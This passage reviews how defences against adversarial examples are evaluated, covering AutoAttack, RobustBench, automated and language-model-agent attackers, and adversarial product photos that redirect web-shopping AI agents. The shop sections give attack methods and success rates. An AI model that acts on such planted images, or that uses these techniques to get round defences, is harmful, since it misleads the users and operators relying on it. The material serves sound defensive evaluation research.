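Tramèr and colleagues estimated that by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, so counting such papers no longer separates careful evaluations from weak ones. *SoK* (2025) collected more detail on 181 papers about defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. For each paper, it recorded whether code was available, whether the defence was tested against an adaptive attacker and what the attacker knew about the defence. A similar survey of purifiers would also need to record the type of gradient the attack used and whether anyone checked that the attack had converged.

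*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, October 2026) shows how much those details matter. Its defence, DGAP, protects systems that distinguish fake speech from real recordings. DGAP first purifies a recording lightly. If this changes the detector's score by an unusual amount, DGAP purifies the original recording much more strongly. Otherwise, it leaves the recording alone.

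For the adaptive test, Kayhan and Yan used BPDA with EOT and included the decision to purify in the attack. To limit computation, they ran only 20 steps with eight draws each, on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings instead of 600 of each. They tested two of their three detectors and left out WavePurifier, a rival diffusion purifier that needs three passes per recording.

The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. A lower rate is better.

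| Detector | No defence | DGAP, attacker unaware of it | DGAP, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 64.17% | 4.25% | 25.00% |
| RawGAT-ST | 23.33% | 4.33% | 13.33% |

The attacker learned to keep the change in score just below DGAP's threshold, so the share of attacked recordings that received strong purification fell from over 90% to about a third.

The true error rates are probably higher. BPDA had worked poorly against DiffPure. In the earlier tests, the attack had also needed 100 steps to fool an undefended RawGAT-ST reliably, so 20 steps were probably too few. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might make DGAP look worse. Leaving out WavePurifier matters less than the weakness of the attack on the purifiers they did test.

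The weak attack also makes the comparison between defences unreliable. BPDA works much better against simple rounding than against diffusion, so it probably gives DGAP an advantage. Even so, rounding the audio values did better than DGAP on AASIST, with an error rate of 16.67%. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP had an error rate of 13.33% and a simple frequency filter had 14.17%, a difference of one recording in 120.

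*PurSAMERE* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker full knowledge of a deterministic purifier, including the random seed, but the attack relies on BPDA. The paper acknowledges that the gradient is approximate and compensates with up to 200 steps, but extra steps don't correct a systematic error. Its comparison with other purifiers uses an average accuracy of 66.23%, measured under attacks on the classifier alone.

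Other recent evaluations are more thorough. Dou and colleagues used exact gradients with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. However, they still compared their purifier with adversarial training using AutoAttack, which tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Lin and colleagues checked their adaptive attack for convergence and gradient masking.

Some researchers use a standard set of attacks in place of the checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 advice to use adaptive and varied attacks and check that they converge, and responds by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images. This may be enough for an ordinary network, but AutoAttack doesn't adapt to a new cleaning step.

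Newer tools check the attack code or look for masking automatically. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that many tests used unverified code and gave attacks unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) describes a program that screens for masked gradients before running computationally intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. That figure doesn't account for masking the program missed. Talluri also cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for proving networks robust, so the software behind a certificate needs testing too.

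## Standard attack suites and automated attackers

The 2019 checklist left developers to choose and tune the attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could badly overstate robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that works on every new defence without retuning, and built one called AutoAttack, which has no settings for users to choose. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

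### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack's main component, APGD, corrects two weaknesses in PGD. One is the fixed step size, which usually makes PGD stop improving after a few steps. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step size at that check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far.

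In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and falls to 8/255 if 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps raised the loss.

PGD's other weakness is its usual loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose a classifier's three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5, with the correct label first. That label gets a probability of about 88%, and the gradient is useful. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the other labels' probabilities become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), uses the scores directly:

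$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here z_y is the correct label's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the multiplication leaves the loss unchanged, because −200/500 equals −2/5. On one published CIFAR-10 network whose gradients had almost entirely vanished, APGD left accuracy at 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a version of DLR.

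AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with DLR, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the classifier's scores and tries up to 5,000 images.

An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. One CIFAR-10 network had accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the individual attacks, and 29.35% under all four together.

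Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, where it was 0.03 points higher. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

For randomised defences, they averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out FAB, because a slight random change can undo its minimal perturbations. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, including two of ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels. ME-Net's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 18.2% without adversarial training and from 52.8% to 26.3% with it. The fixed suite exposed most of the overstatement, though the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy further, to 13%, for the version without adversarial training.

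### What RobustBench accepts

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard. They run the test themselves, independently of the model's developers. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has found, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. They also exclude three types of defence for which they know of no reliable standard test:

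| Rule | Reason | Restoration defences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients must not be zero in general | Gradient attacks fail, and BPDA is hard to standardise | Bit-depth reduction, JPEG, image quilting |
| The same input must always give the same output | Averaging gradients may not be enough, and robust accuracy needs a different definition | Random resizing, ME-Net, DiffPure |
| Classification must not include an optimisation loop | Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive | Defense-GAN, PixelDefend |

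These rules exclude most of the restoration defences discussed so far, so a purifier's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it fails. But an ordinary denoising network that cleans the image in one pass, like the guided denoiser, would satisfy all three rules. The organisers preferred reliable figures to a leaderboard open to every defence, and said they would lift the rules if reliable tests became available.

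*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for not comparing robust models with ordinary ones. In April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was an adversarially trained network from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy.

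Many of the leading networks trained on millions of synthetic images, and one of the papers behind them attributes its improvement to better diffusion models. Its WideResNet-28-10 kept 67.31% accuracy, while DiffPure, with a classifier of the same design, kept less than 50% in the strongest single-draw tests. At this budget, diffusion models have so far been more useful for making training images than for cleaning attacked ones.

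### When a high AutoAttack score misleads

AutoAttack can overstate the robustness even of models that RobustBench accepts. The table shows what happened when developers added a component to an already robust network. MeanSparse simplifies a network's internal values, and SODEF is the differential-equation layer from the 2022 re-tests, used here with a stronger network. The first, second and last rows are for CIFAR-10, and the third comes from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

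| Addition | Network alone, lowest accuracy found | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, top network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack. However, the gains from MeanSparse disappeared under BPDA, and the gain from SODEF disappeared under adversarial examples made for the original network. In two rows, the network with the addition scored about half a point lower than the original, but this is weak evidence that the addition did harm, because the original networks faced fewer extra attacks.

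AutoAttack includes an automatic warning for results like these. It appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved, which is one of the five warning signs of masked gradients. The organisers added it after testing the k-Winners-Take-All network, which kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% when they ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once. The leaderboard marks SODEF as potentially unreliable but not the MeanSparse networks, so a score without a warning isn't necessarily accurate.

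AutoAttack runs the same four attacks against every defence, so it is not adaptive. A developer can also keep revising a defence until AutoAttack fails, without making the defence more robust. RobustBench invited adaptive attacks partly to guard against this.

For a purifier, the name "AutoAttack" also doesn't specify the most important detail, how the gradient passes through the cleaning step. If no gradient gets through, three of the four attacks fail, leaving only the random search. DiffPure's original score came from AutoAttack with inaccurate gradients. Lee and Kim found that PGD was a stronger attack than AutoAttack even with more accurate gradients.

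### Searching for an adaptive attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate part of the work of adapting attacks. They noticed that experts often combine the same parts, so they wrote a program that searches for combinations. It can choose among eight basic attacks, their settings and many loss functions. It can also change the attacker's copy of the defended model by removing a layer or using BPDA with one of three stand-ins.

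The program first looks for the version of the model that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images. It tests the best 16 on 200 images, and the best four of those on 400. The most successful attack becomes the first in a sequence. The program repeats the search on the images for which the attacks so far have failed, usually until it has three attacks. It always checks the finished adversarial examples on the real defence.

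Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On ten of them, the program reduced accuracy by at least three percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and on one of those by over 50 points more. On the other 14, the results were similar, but the attacks the program found typically ran twice as fast.

One defence combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the classifier's output scores. Yao and colleagues added it to a network with 5.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, and accuracy appeared to rise to 15.27%, even though AutoAttack used BPDA. The search removed the distorting layer from the attacker's copy of the network and reduced accuracy to 5.24%.

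The search also found that the best stand-in depends on the defence. The identity function worked best for JPEG, because the trained stand-ins overfitted their limited training data. For thermometer encoding, a small trained network worked better than the identity function, reducing accuracy to 3.7% rather than 18.5%.

The program changed the measured accuracy of five leading adversarially trained networks by less than 0.1 points. This is some evidence that the AutoAttack figures were already close to the true values, but the search found only variations of APGD for these networks and might have missed a different kind of attack.

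Giving an automated search more computing time can greatly change its result. On an adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and Yao and colleagues' automated search left 63.56%. When they raised the search's time limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The first two results nearly agreed, but both overestimated accuracy under attack by more than 45 points.

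The search can also use only the components its designers supplied. The useful techniques against DiffPure, which appeared a year later, were exact gradients through the whole purifier and a shorter diffusion process as a surrogate. The program had no shorter process and no way to reduce the memory needed for gradients through such a long computation. Removing the purifier from the attacker's copy of the model would have produced an attack on the classifier alone.

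Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. Yao and colleagues later automated the trial and error but expected experts to continue inventing new kinds of attack, so the two groups disagree less than the quotation suggests.

### Agents that read the defence's code

A language-model agent, which can read files, write programs and run them, isn't restricted to a fixed list of parts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in an early version of *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether such agents could break published defences on their own. To collect the defences, they

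1. filtered 612,495 research papers down to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples;
2. used a language model to narrow these to 1,652 possible defence papers;
3. selected by hand 211 different defences with public code;
4. tried to run the code, and got it working for 46 papers.

Some papers had several defences or implementations, so the total was 51. Carlini and colleagues added 24 simplified defences from a Google course, whose teachers had rewritten published ideas to make the code easy to analyse.

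The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the classifier, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It may also receive the paper, though this didn't help in early tests. It must return 1,000 attacked images. The attack counts as successful if the classifier's accuracy on them is below half its clean accuracy.

This threshold is easy to check but misses some important results. DiffPure's clean accuracy is about 89%, so an attack counts as successful only if it reduces accuracy below 44.5%. An attack that reduced accuracy from 70.64% to 46% would count as a failure, even though it would refute the original claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the accuracy each defence retains under attack.

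The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these success rates for agents built on Anthropic's Claude models and for the strongest combination of agents:

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

### Why real code was harder

The early version shows where the agents got stuck by dividing the task into four steps and counting how many of the 51 real defences each agent got through at each step. Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned 31 of them into functions that take an image and return label probabilities. It made 22 of these differentiable, found a useful one-step attack for 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had tried to compute a gradient.

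Many of the defences changed the input with ordinary Python code that the agent couldn't convert into differentiable operations. It also abandoned correct conversions of some randomised defences because their outputs didn't match exactly between runs. Both problems are common with restoration defences. In one case, the agent wrote a gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which wasn't zero but gave no useful direction for an attack.

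The agents also struggled with old software. They broke none of the sixteen defences that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and kept calling functions that this version didn't have. Much of the gap between real and simplified defences therefore exists because research code is hard to work with, and a defence's survival for this reason is not evidence that it is robust.

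These scores date from July 2025 and don't measure what 2026 models can do. The project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented new attacks on language models, and that these attacks significantly outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This weakens the argument that automation can only recombine what experts have supplied, although the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. The result also doesn't establish how well agents would attack an image purifier.

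### What an automated attack can establish

An agent could make adaptive testing routine. In the early version of AutoAdvExBench, attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a developer could run one after every change to a defence. The developer can also easily verify a successful attack by checking the finished images separately, whether a person or an agent produced them.

But a successful attack on the benchmark's copy of a defence doesn't always refute the original claim. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them.

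A failed attack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how much it should reassure anyone depends on how often the agent succeeds against defences that can be broken. Suppose 90% of new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 37% of those. If it fails on a new defence, the probability that the defence is breakable falls only from 90% to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.63}{0.9 \times 0.63 + 0.1} \approx 85\%.$$

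If the agent could break 95% of breakable defences, the same failure would lower the probability to about 31%. Even this figure would be too low if the developer had revised the defence repeatedly until the agent failed, because the revisions might have exploited the agent's weaknesses.

Releasing code, as recommended in the 2019 checklist, helps later testers only if the code still runs. Most of the papers selected for AutoAdvExBench dropped out, mainly because their code relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. If the code does run, a stronger agent can retest an old defence with little effort.

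## A purifier in front of a web-reading agent: what changes when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the defences so far protect a classifier that receives a single photograph. An AI agent that shops on the web reads a screenshot of a whole page, and strangers supply many of the pictures on it. A seller who uploads a slightly altered product photo may be able to make the agent choose that product. A purifier can clean the screenshot before the agent reads it, but a seller who knows this can design the alteration with the cleaning in mind.

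### JPEG and a seller who expects it

In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built a mock web shop that displays five products in a row. Their attacker controls one product photo, which covers 6.7% of the page, and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attacker doesn't know where the photo will appear or which products will surround it.

Their attack, PRAC, increases the share of the model's visual attention that falls on the photo. Attention is the weight a language model gives each part of its input while it writes its answer. PRAC can't aim for a particular click, because the click's coordinates depend on the photo's position. The attack averages gradients over all five positions and regularly swaps the neighbouring products, much as EOT averages over random transformations.

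An agent using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B chose the altered product 93.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the original photo. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success to 21.6%, almost the rate without an attack. Seip and Hein then included a smooth approximation of JPEG in the optimisation and tested the new photos with real JPEG. They did the same for three other models:

| Agent's model | No JPEG | JPEG, attacker unaware of it | JPEG, attack optimised through it |
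|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

The adaptive attack regained between 17% and 44% of the success that JPEG had removed. JPEG therefore kept more than half of its effect on every model, although a better attack might regain more. Seip and Hein conclude that JPEG is not a reliable defence. They also warn that strong image transformations may make small text harder for an agent to read, but they did not measure this.

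Some attacks survive JPEG without being designed for it. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, attacked web agents with changes of up to 16/255, targeting the few words in the model's answer that determine the click. JPEG at the same quality of 75 reduced their success rate only from 91.9% to 75.2%. Seip and Hein used different agents and budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack method. But it shows that a single oblivious result is weak evidence about JPEG in general.

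### The AgenticPure protocol

Lin and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers in a similar shop, using a protocol they call AgenticPure. A search box contains a product's name. The agent, again built on Qwen3-VL-8B, must choose the matching card from five, each with a photo, a number, a price and a rating. The attacker picks one of the wrong cards and changes its photo by up to 64/255.

Diffusion purifiers usually work on images of 256 × 256 pixels, but the page measures 960 × 540. Shrinking the page to fit lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 16.5 percentage points. Shrinking photographs containing text lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues therefore cut the page into overlapping tiles, purified each tile at its original resolution and blended the results.

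Their main purifier, DC-4, is a shortened version of the published method Divide-and-Conquer. It adds more noise to the regions that the agent's vision network responds to most strongly, and less elsewhere. It runs the diffusion model four times instead of 200, which cuts the time for one draw on a shop page from 45.57 seconds to 1.05 seconds. The agent's scores are averaged over four draws. Seip and Hein had dismissed diffusion purifiers for such agents as too slow, but that objection is weaker at this speed.

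For the oblivious test, Lin and colleagues computed eight perturbations on the undefended agent. Five are smooth, low-frequency changes. The other three are optimised to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites often process uploaded photos in these ways. On each page, they score a defence against the perturbation that harms it most.

For the adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises on the page that the agent will see. The attacker

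1. starts from a perturbation in the bank;
2. runs the page through the defence and the agent, averaging over two new noise draws at each step;
3. computes the exact gradient through the tiles and every denoising step, with checkpointing to save memory, or uses BPDA if the defence is JPEG;
4. takes 60 PGD steps, in one run changing pixels directly and in another using only smooth patterns;
5. tests both results and the original perturbation on new draws, and keeps the worst score.

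Lin and colleagues give a 95% interval for each accuracy. They calculate it by resampling the tested pages 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the accuracy each time. The interval shows how much the result might change with a different selection of pages, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a better attack exists.

Lin and colleagues also held out 300 pages whose product classes did not appear on the development pages, which guards against settings that suit only the pages used to choose them. On the 273 held-out pages that the undefended agent answered correctly, DC-4 kept 83.2% accuracy against the bank, close to its 87.5% on the 60 development pages. They ran the adaptive attack only on development pages, so the held-out result supports only the figure for the oblivious attack.

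### Comparing defences at the same clean cost

A defence can stop many attacks by degrading the image, but this can also make the agent worse at its tasks. Han and colleagues added random noise of up to 16/255 to every product image. This cut the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of the tasks it had completed on clean pages without the noise.

Lin and colleagues therefore compare defences at matched clean cost. The clean cost c of a defence is the accuracy it takes away on pages that nobody has attacked. To match a purifier D with JPEG, they choose the quality setting q* that costs as much as possible without costing more than D:

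$$q^{*} = \arg\max_{q}\; c(\text{JPEG}_q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\text{JPEG}_q) \le c(D).$$

JPEG is a useful comparison because it is fast, familiar and needs no neural network. If it gives the same protection at the same clean cost, the purifier's extra computation buys nothing. Without a rule for choosing the quality, a developer could make almost any purifier look good by comparing it with very light compression. These are some of the results on the shop pages, with purifiers at a fixed noise level included for comparison:

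| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Accuracy against the oblivious bank |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 1.0 | 28.3% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 4.0 | 30.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% |

DC-4 loses 3.0 points on clean pages, which roughly matches JPEG at quality 60. Quality 75 appears to lose more points than quality 60 despite compressing the picture less, but this is probably chance in a sample of 200 clean pages. The imprecise match hardly affects the comparison, because even quality 10, which loses more than twice as many points on clean pages, kept only 68.3%.

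A different problem favours the purifier, because the three hardened perturbations were made to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95, as well as rescaling, noise and blur, but not diffusion. The attacker is formally unaware of every defence, but has prepared for JPEG and not for DC-4. Testing each defence with an attack optimised through that defence removes this imbalance.

### What the adaptive attack left

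The table shows the results on the 60 development pages, with 95% intervals for the adaptive attack. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 16/255. DC-4+ is DC-4 with more noise in the less important regions.

| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Oblivious bank | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Gaussian noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
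| Diffusion, noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |

DC-4 and JPEG lost similar amounts when the attacker knew the defence (30.0 and 31.7 points), but JPEG started from a much lower score. When both defences reduced performance on clean inputs equally, DC-4 still scored 49 points higher, so its advantage in the oblivious test did not come only from perturbations prepared for JPEG.

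DC-4's true lead over JPEG could be much smaller than measured, because a better attack could lower JPEG's score by at most another 8.3 points but DC-4's by up to 57.5. JPEG is also easier to attack well.

DC-4+ has the most striking result, and a plausible reason is that it raises the lower of the two noise levels from 0.2 to 0.3. The region that receives extra noise covers 15% of the page, while the five product photos together cover about 30%, so at least half of the photo area receives only the lower level. But more noise also makes the attacker's gradients less consistent, and two draws per step may be too few to average out the noise. DC-4+ also reduces clean performance more, so it should be compared with JPEG at quality 50, which reduces it by 5.0 points. Lin and colleagues did not test that JPEG setting with the adaptive attack.

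### Why the purifier figures are upper bounds

To check whether 60 steps were enough, Lin and colleagues continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart with APGD. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for the purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.2, which means three more pages failed. For DC-4 it fell from 97.5% to 95.0%. Increasing the draws per step from two to eight at the end of the longer attack lowered DC-4's accuracy by another 2.5 points and didn't change the other purifier's.

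The 15-point drop shows that the main attack had not reached its full effect on at least one purifier. The drop can't simply be subtracted from the 50.8% in the table, because both purifiers had at least 95% accuracy on these 20 pages after 60 steps, compared with less than 60% on the full set. Either the pages were unusually hard to attack or the check used a different score. The results are more reassuring for DC-4. Lin and colleagues don't report this check for DC-4+, whose figure most needs it.

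Their test for gradient masking used ten pages and attacks that changed pixels directly:

| Budget | DC-4 | Diffusion, noise level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

DC-4's small rise at 24/255 is only half a page, so it means little. The sharp fall at 128/255 shows that the gradients help the attacker somewhat. The remaining 30% doesn't necessarily mean the attack is broken, although accuracy well above chance at such a large budget would suggest that for an ordinary classifier. The attacker here can't alter the photo of the correct product, so the agent might still choose the correct card even if the wrong photo became a perfect picture of the requested item.

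The adaptive results come from 60 pages, so DC-4's accuracy could easily be 12 points higher or lower on another selection of similar pages. Lin and colleagues repeated the oblivious test, but not the adaptive one, on another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. There, DC-4 kept 78.3% against the hardened perturbations, and the best matched simple transformation kept 28.3%.

The budget of 64/255 is eight times PRAC's. A purifier that truly withstands changes of that size also withstands smaller ones, but 57.5% is only an upper bound, so it guarantees nothing at 8/255. The only adaptive test on shop pages at that smaller budget is the ten-page check. The 64/255 result can't be ranked against DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 because both the task and the budget differ.

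### Knowing the type of defence but not the details

Many real attackers would fall between these two extremes. A seller might guess that the agent uses JPEG without knowing the quality setting. Lin and colleagues tested this on 126 photographs containing text, with changes of up to 8/255. The agent kept 66.9% accuracy behind JPEG at quality 20 when the hardened perturbation in the bank had been prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. The attacker could lower this to 57.1%, still without knowing the exact setting, by adding a perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, a range that includes 20.

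*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests the same situation on purifiers. The attacker builds each adversarial example using one stand-in, a diffusion purifier that takes only three denoising steps, and then submits it to eight other purifiers without having queried them or used their gradients. Every purifier feeds the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knows. The attack takes 40 PGD steps, with five draws at each step and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The test uses 500 images that all the systems classify correctly before the attack.

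The table gives the share of images that fooled each system. In the last column, the stand-in was a simple filter that replaces each pixel with the mean of its neighbourhood.

| Target purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Diffusion stand-in | Mean-filter stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% (same filter) |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
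| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

The diffusion stand-in raised the average success rate across the eight purifiers to 79.5%. The paper's own average of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier. At 8/255, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against each purifier. Preparing an example took 2.3 minutes, so an attacker doesn't need the compute-intensive gradient through the real purifier.

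The results in the last column suggest that the shared classifier doesn't fully explain why the attack transfers. An example that fools ResNet-50 strongly enough might survive any cleaning step, but examples built through the mean filter rarely fooled DiffPure or Divide-and-Conquer, even with the same classifier. The stand-in has to resemble the target in what it removes and what it lets through. In support of this, the paper maps which pixels still respond to small changes after purification and finds that the maps of all the purifiers overlap. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work if the attacker also had to guess the classifier.

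A seller who suspects that an agent uses some diffusion purifier could download one and optimise a perturbation through it. AgenticPure doesn't test this attack, because its bank contains no perturbation built through a diffusion purifier. The 69.6% attack success rate against Divide-and-Conquer can't be applied directly to the shop, because that version used half as much noise as DC-4 and protected a classifier rather than an agent. But it is a strong reason to doubt that DC-4's 87.5% would hold against a seller who had guessed only the type of defence.

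### When an oblivious figure is a fair claim

A figure measured with oblivious attacks can fairly describe photos that are already in circulation. If a shopping service adds a purifier today, such a figure can estimate how many altered photos uploaded last month will still mislead its agent, because those photos can't change in response. That estimate holds only until sellers learn about the purifier and upload new photos made to get past it.

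A non-adaptive test can also show that a defence fails. DiffCAP, a purifier designed for models that read both images and text, kept only 30.0% accuracy against the bank in the shop, even though the bank was not designed to defeat it.

A claim that depends on the attacker's ignorance needs a reason to expect the attacker to stay ignorant. In the shop, the reasons are weak. Qwen3-VL is public, and Seip and Hein point out that an attacker can test several images in advance and upload the best one. An attacker could easily guess that the defence uses JPEG compression, and an attack built against a substitute diffusion purifier may work even if the exact purifier stays secret.

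The label should state these conditions. Lin and colleagues call their result against oblivious attacks "grey-box robust accuracy" and define the term carefully, but someone who sees only the number may take it for accuracy against the worst permitted perturbation. It is clearer to report "recovered accuracy" together with the perturbation budget, the model used to make the perturbations and any processing they were designed to survive. For example, DC-4's recovered accuracy is 87.5% against perturbations of up to 64/255 made for the undefended Qwen3-VL-8B, some of them hardened against ordinary web processing.

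The abstract of the AgenticPure paper gives DC-4's accuracy against the hardened perturbations as 85.0%. It should also report that DC-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5% under adaptive attack. The paper's conclusion omits this result too, although it reports JPEG's fall from 40.0% to 8.3% in the same test.
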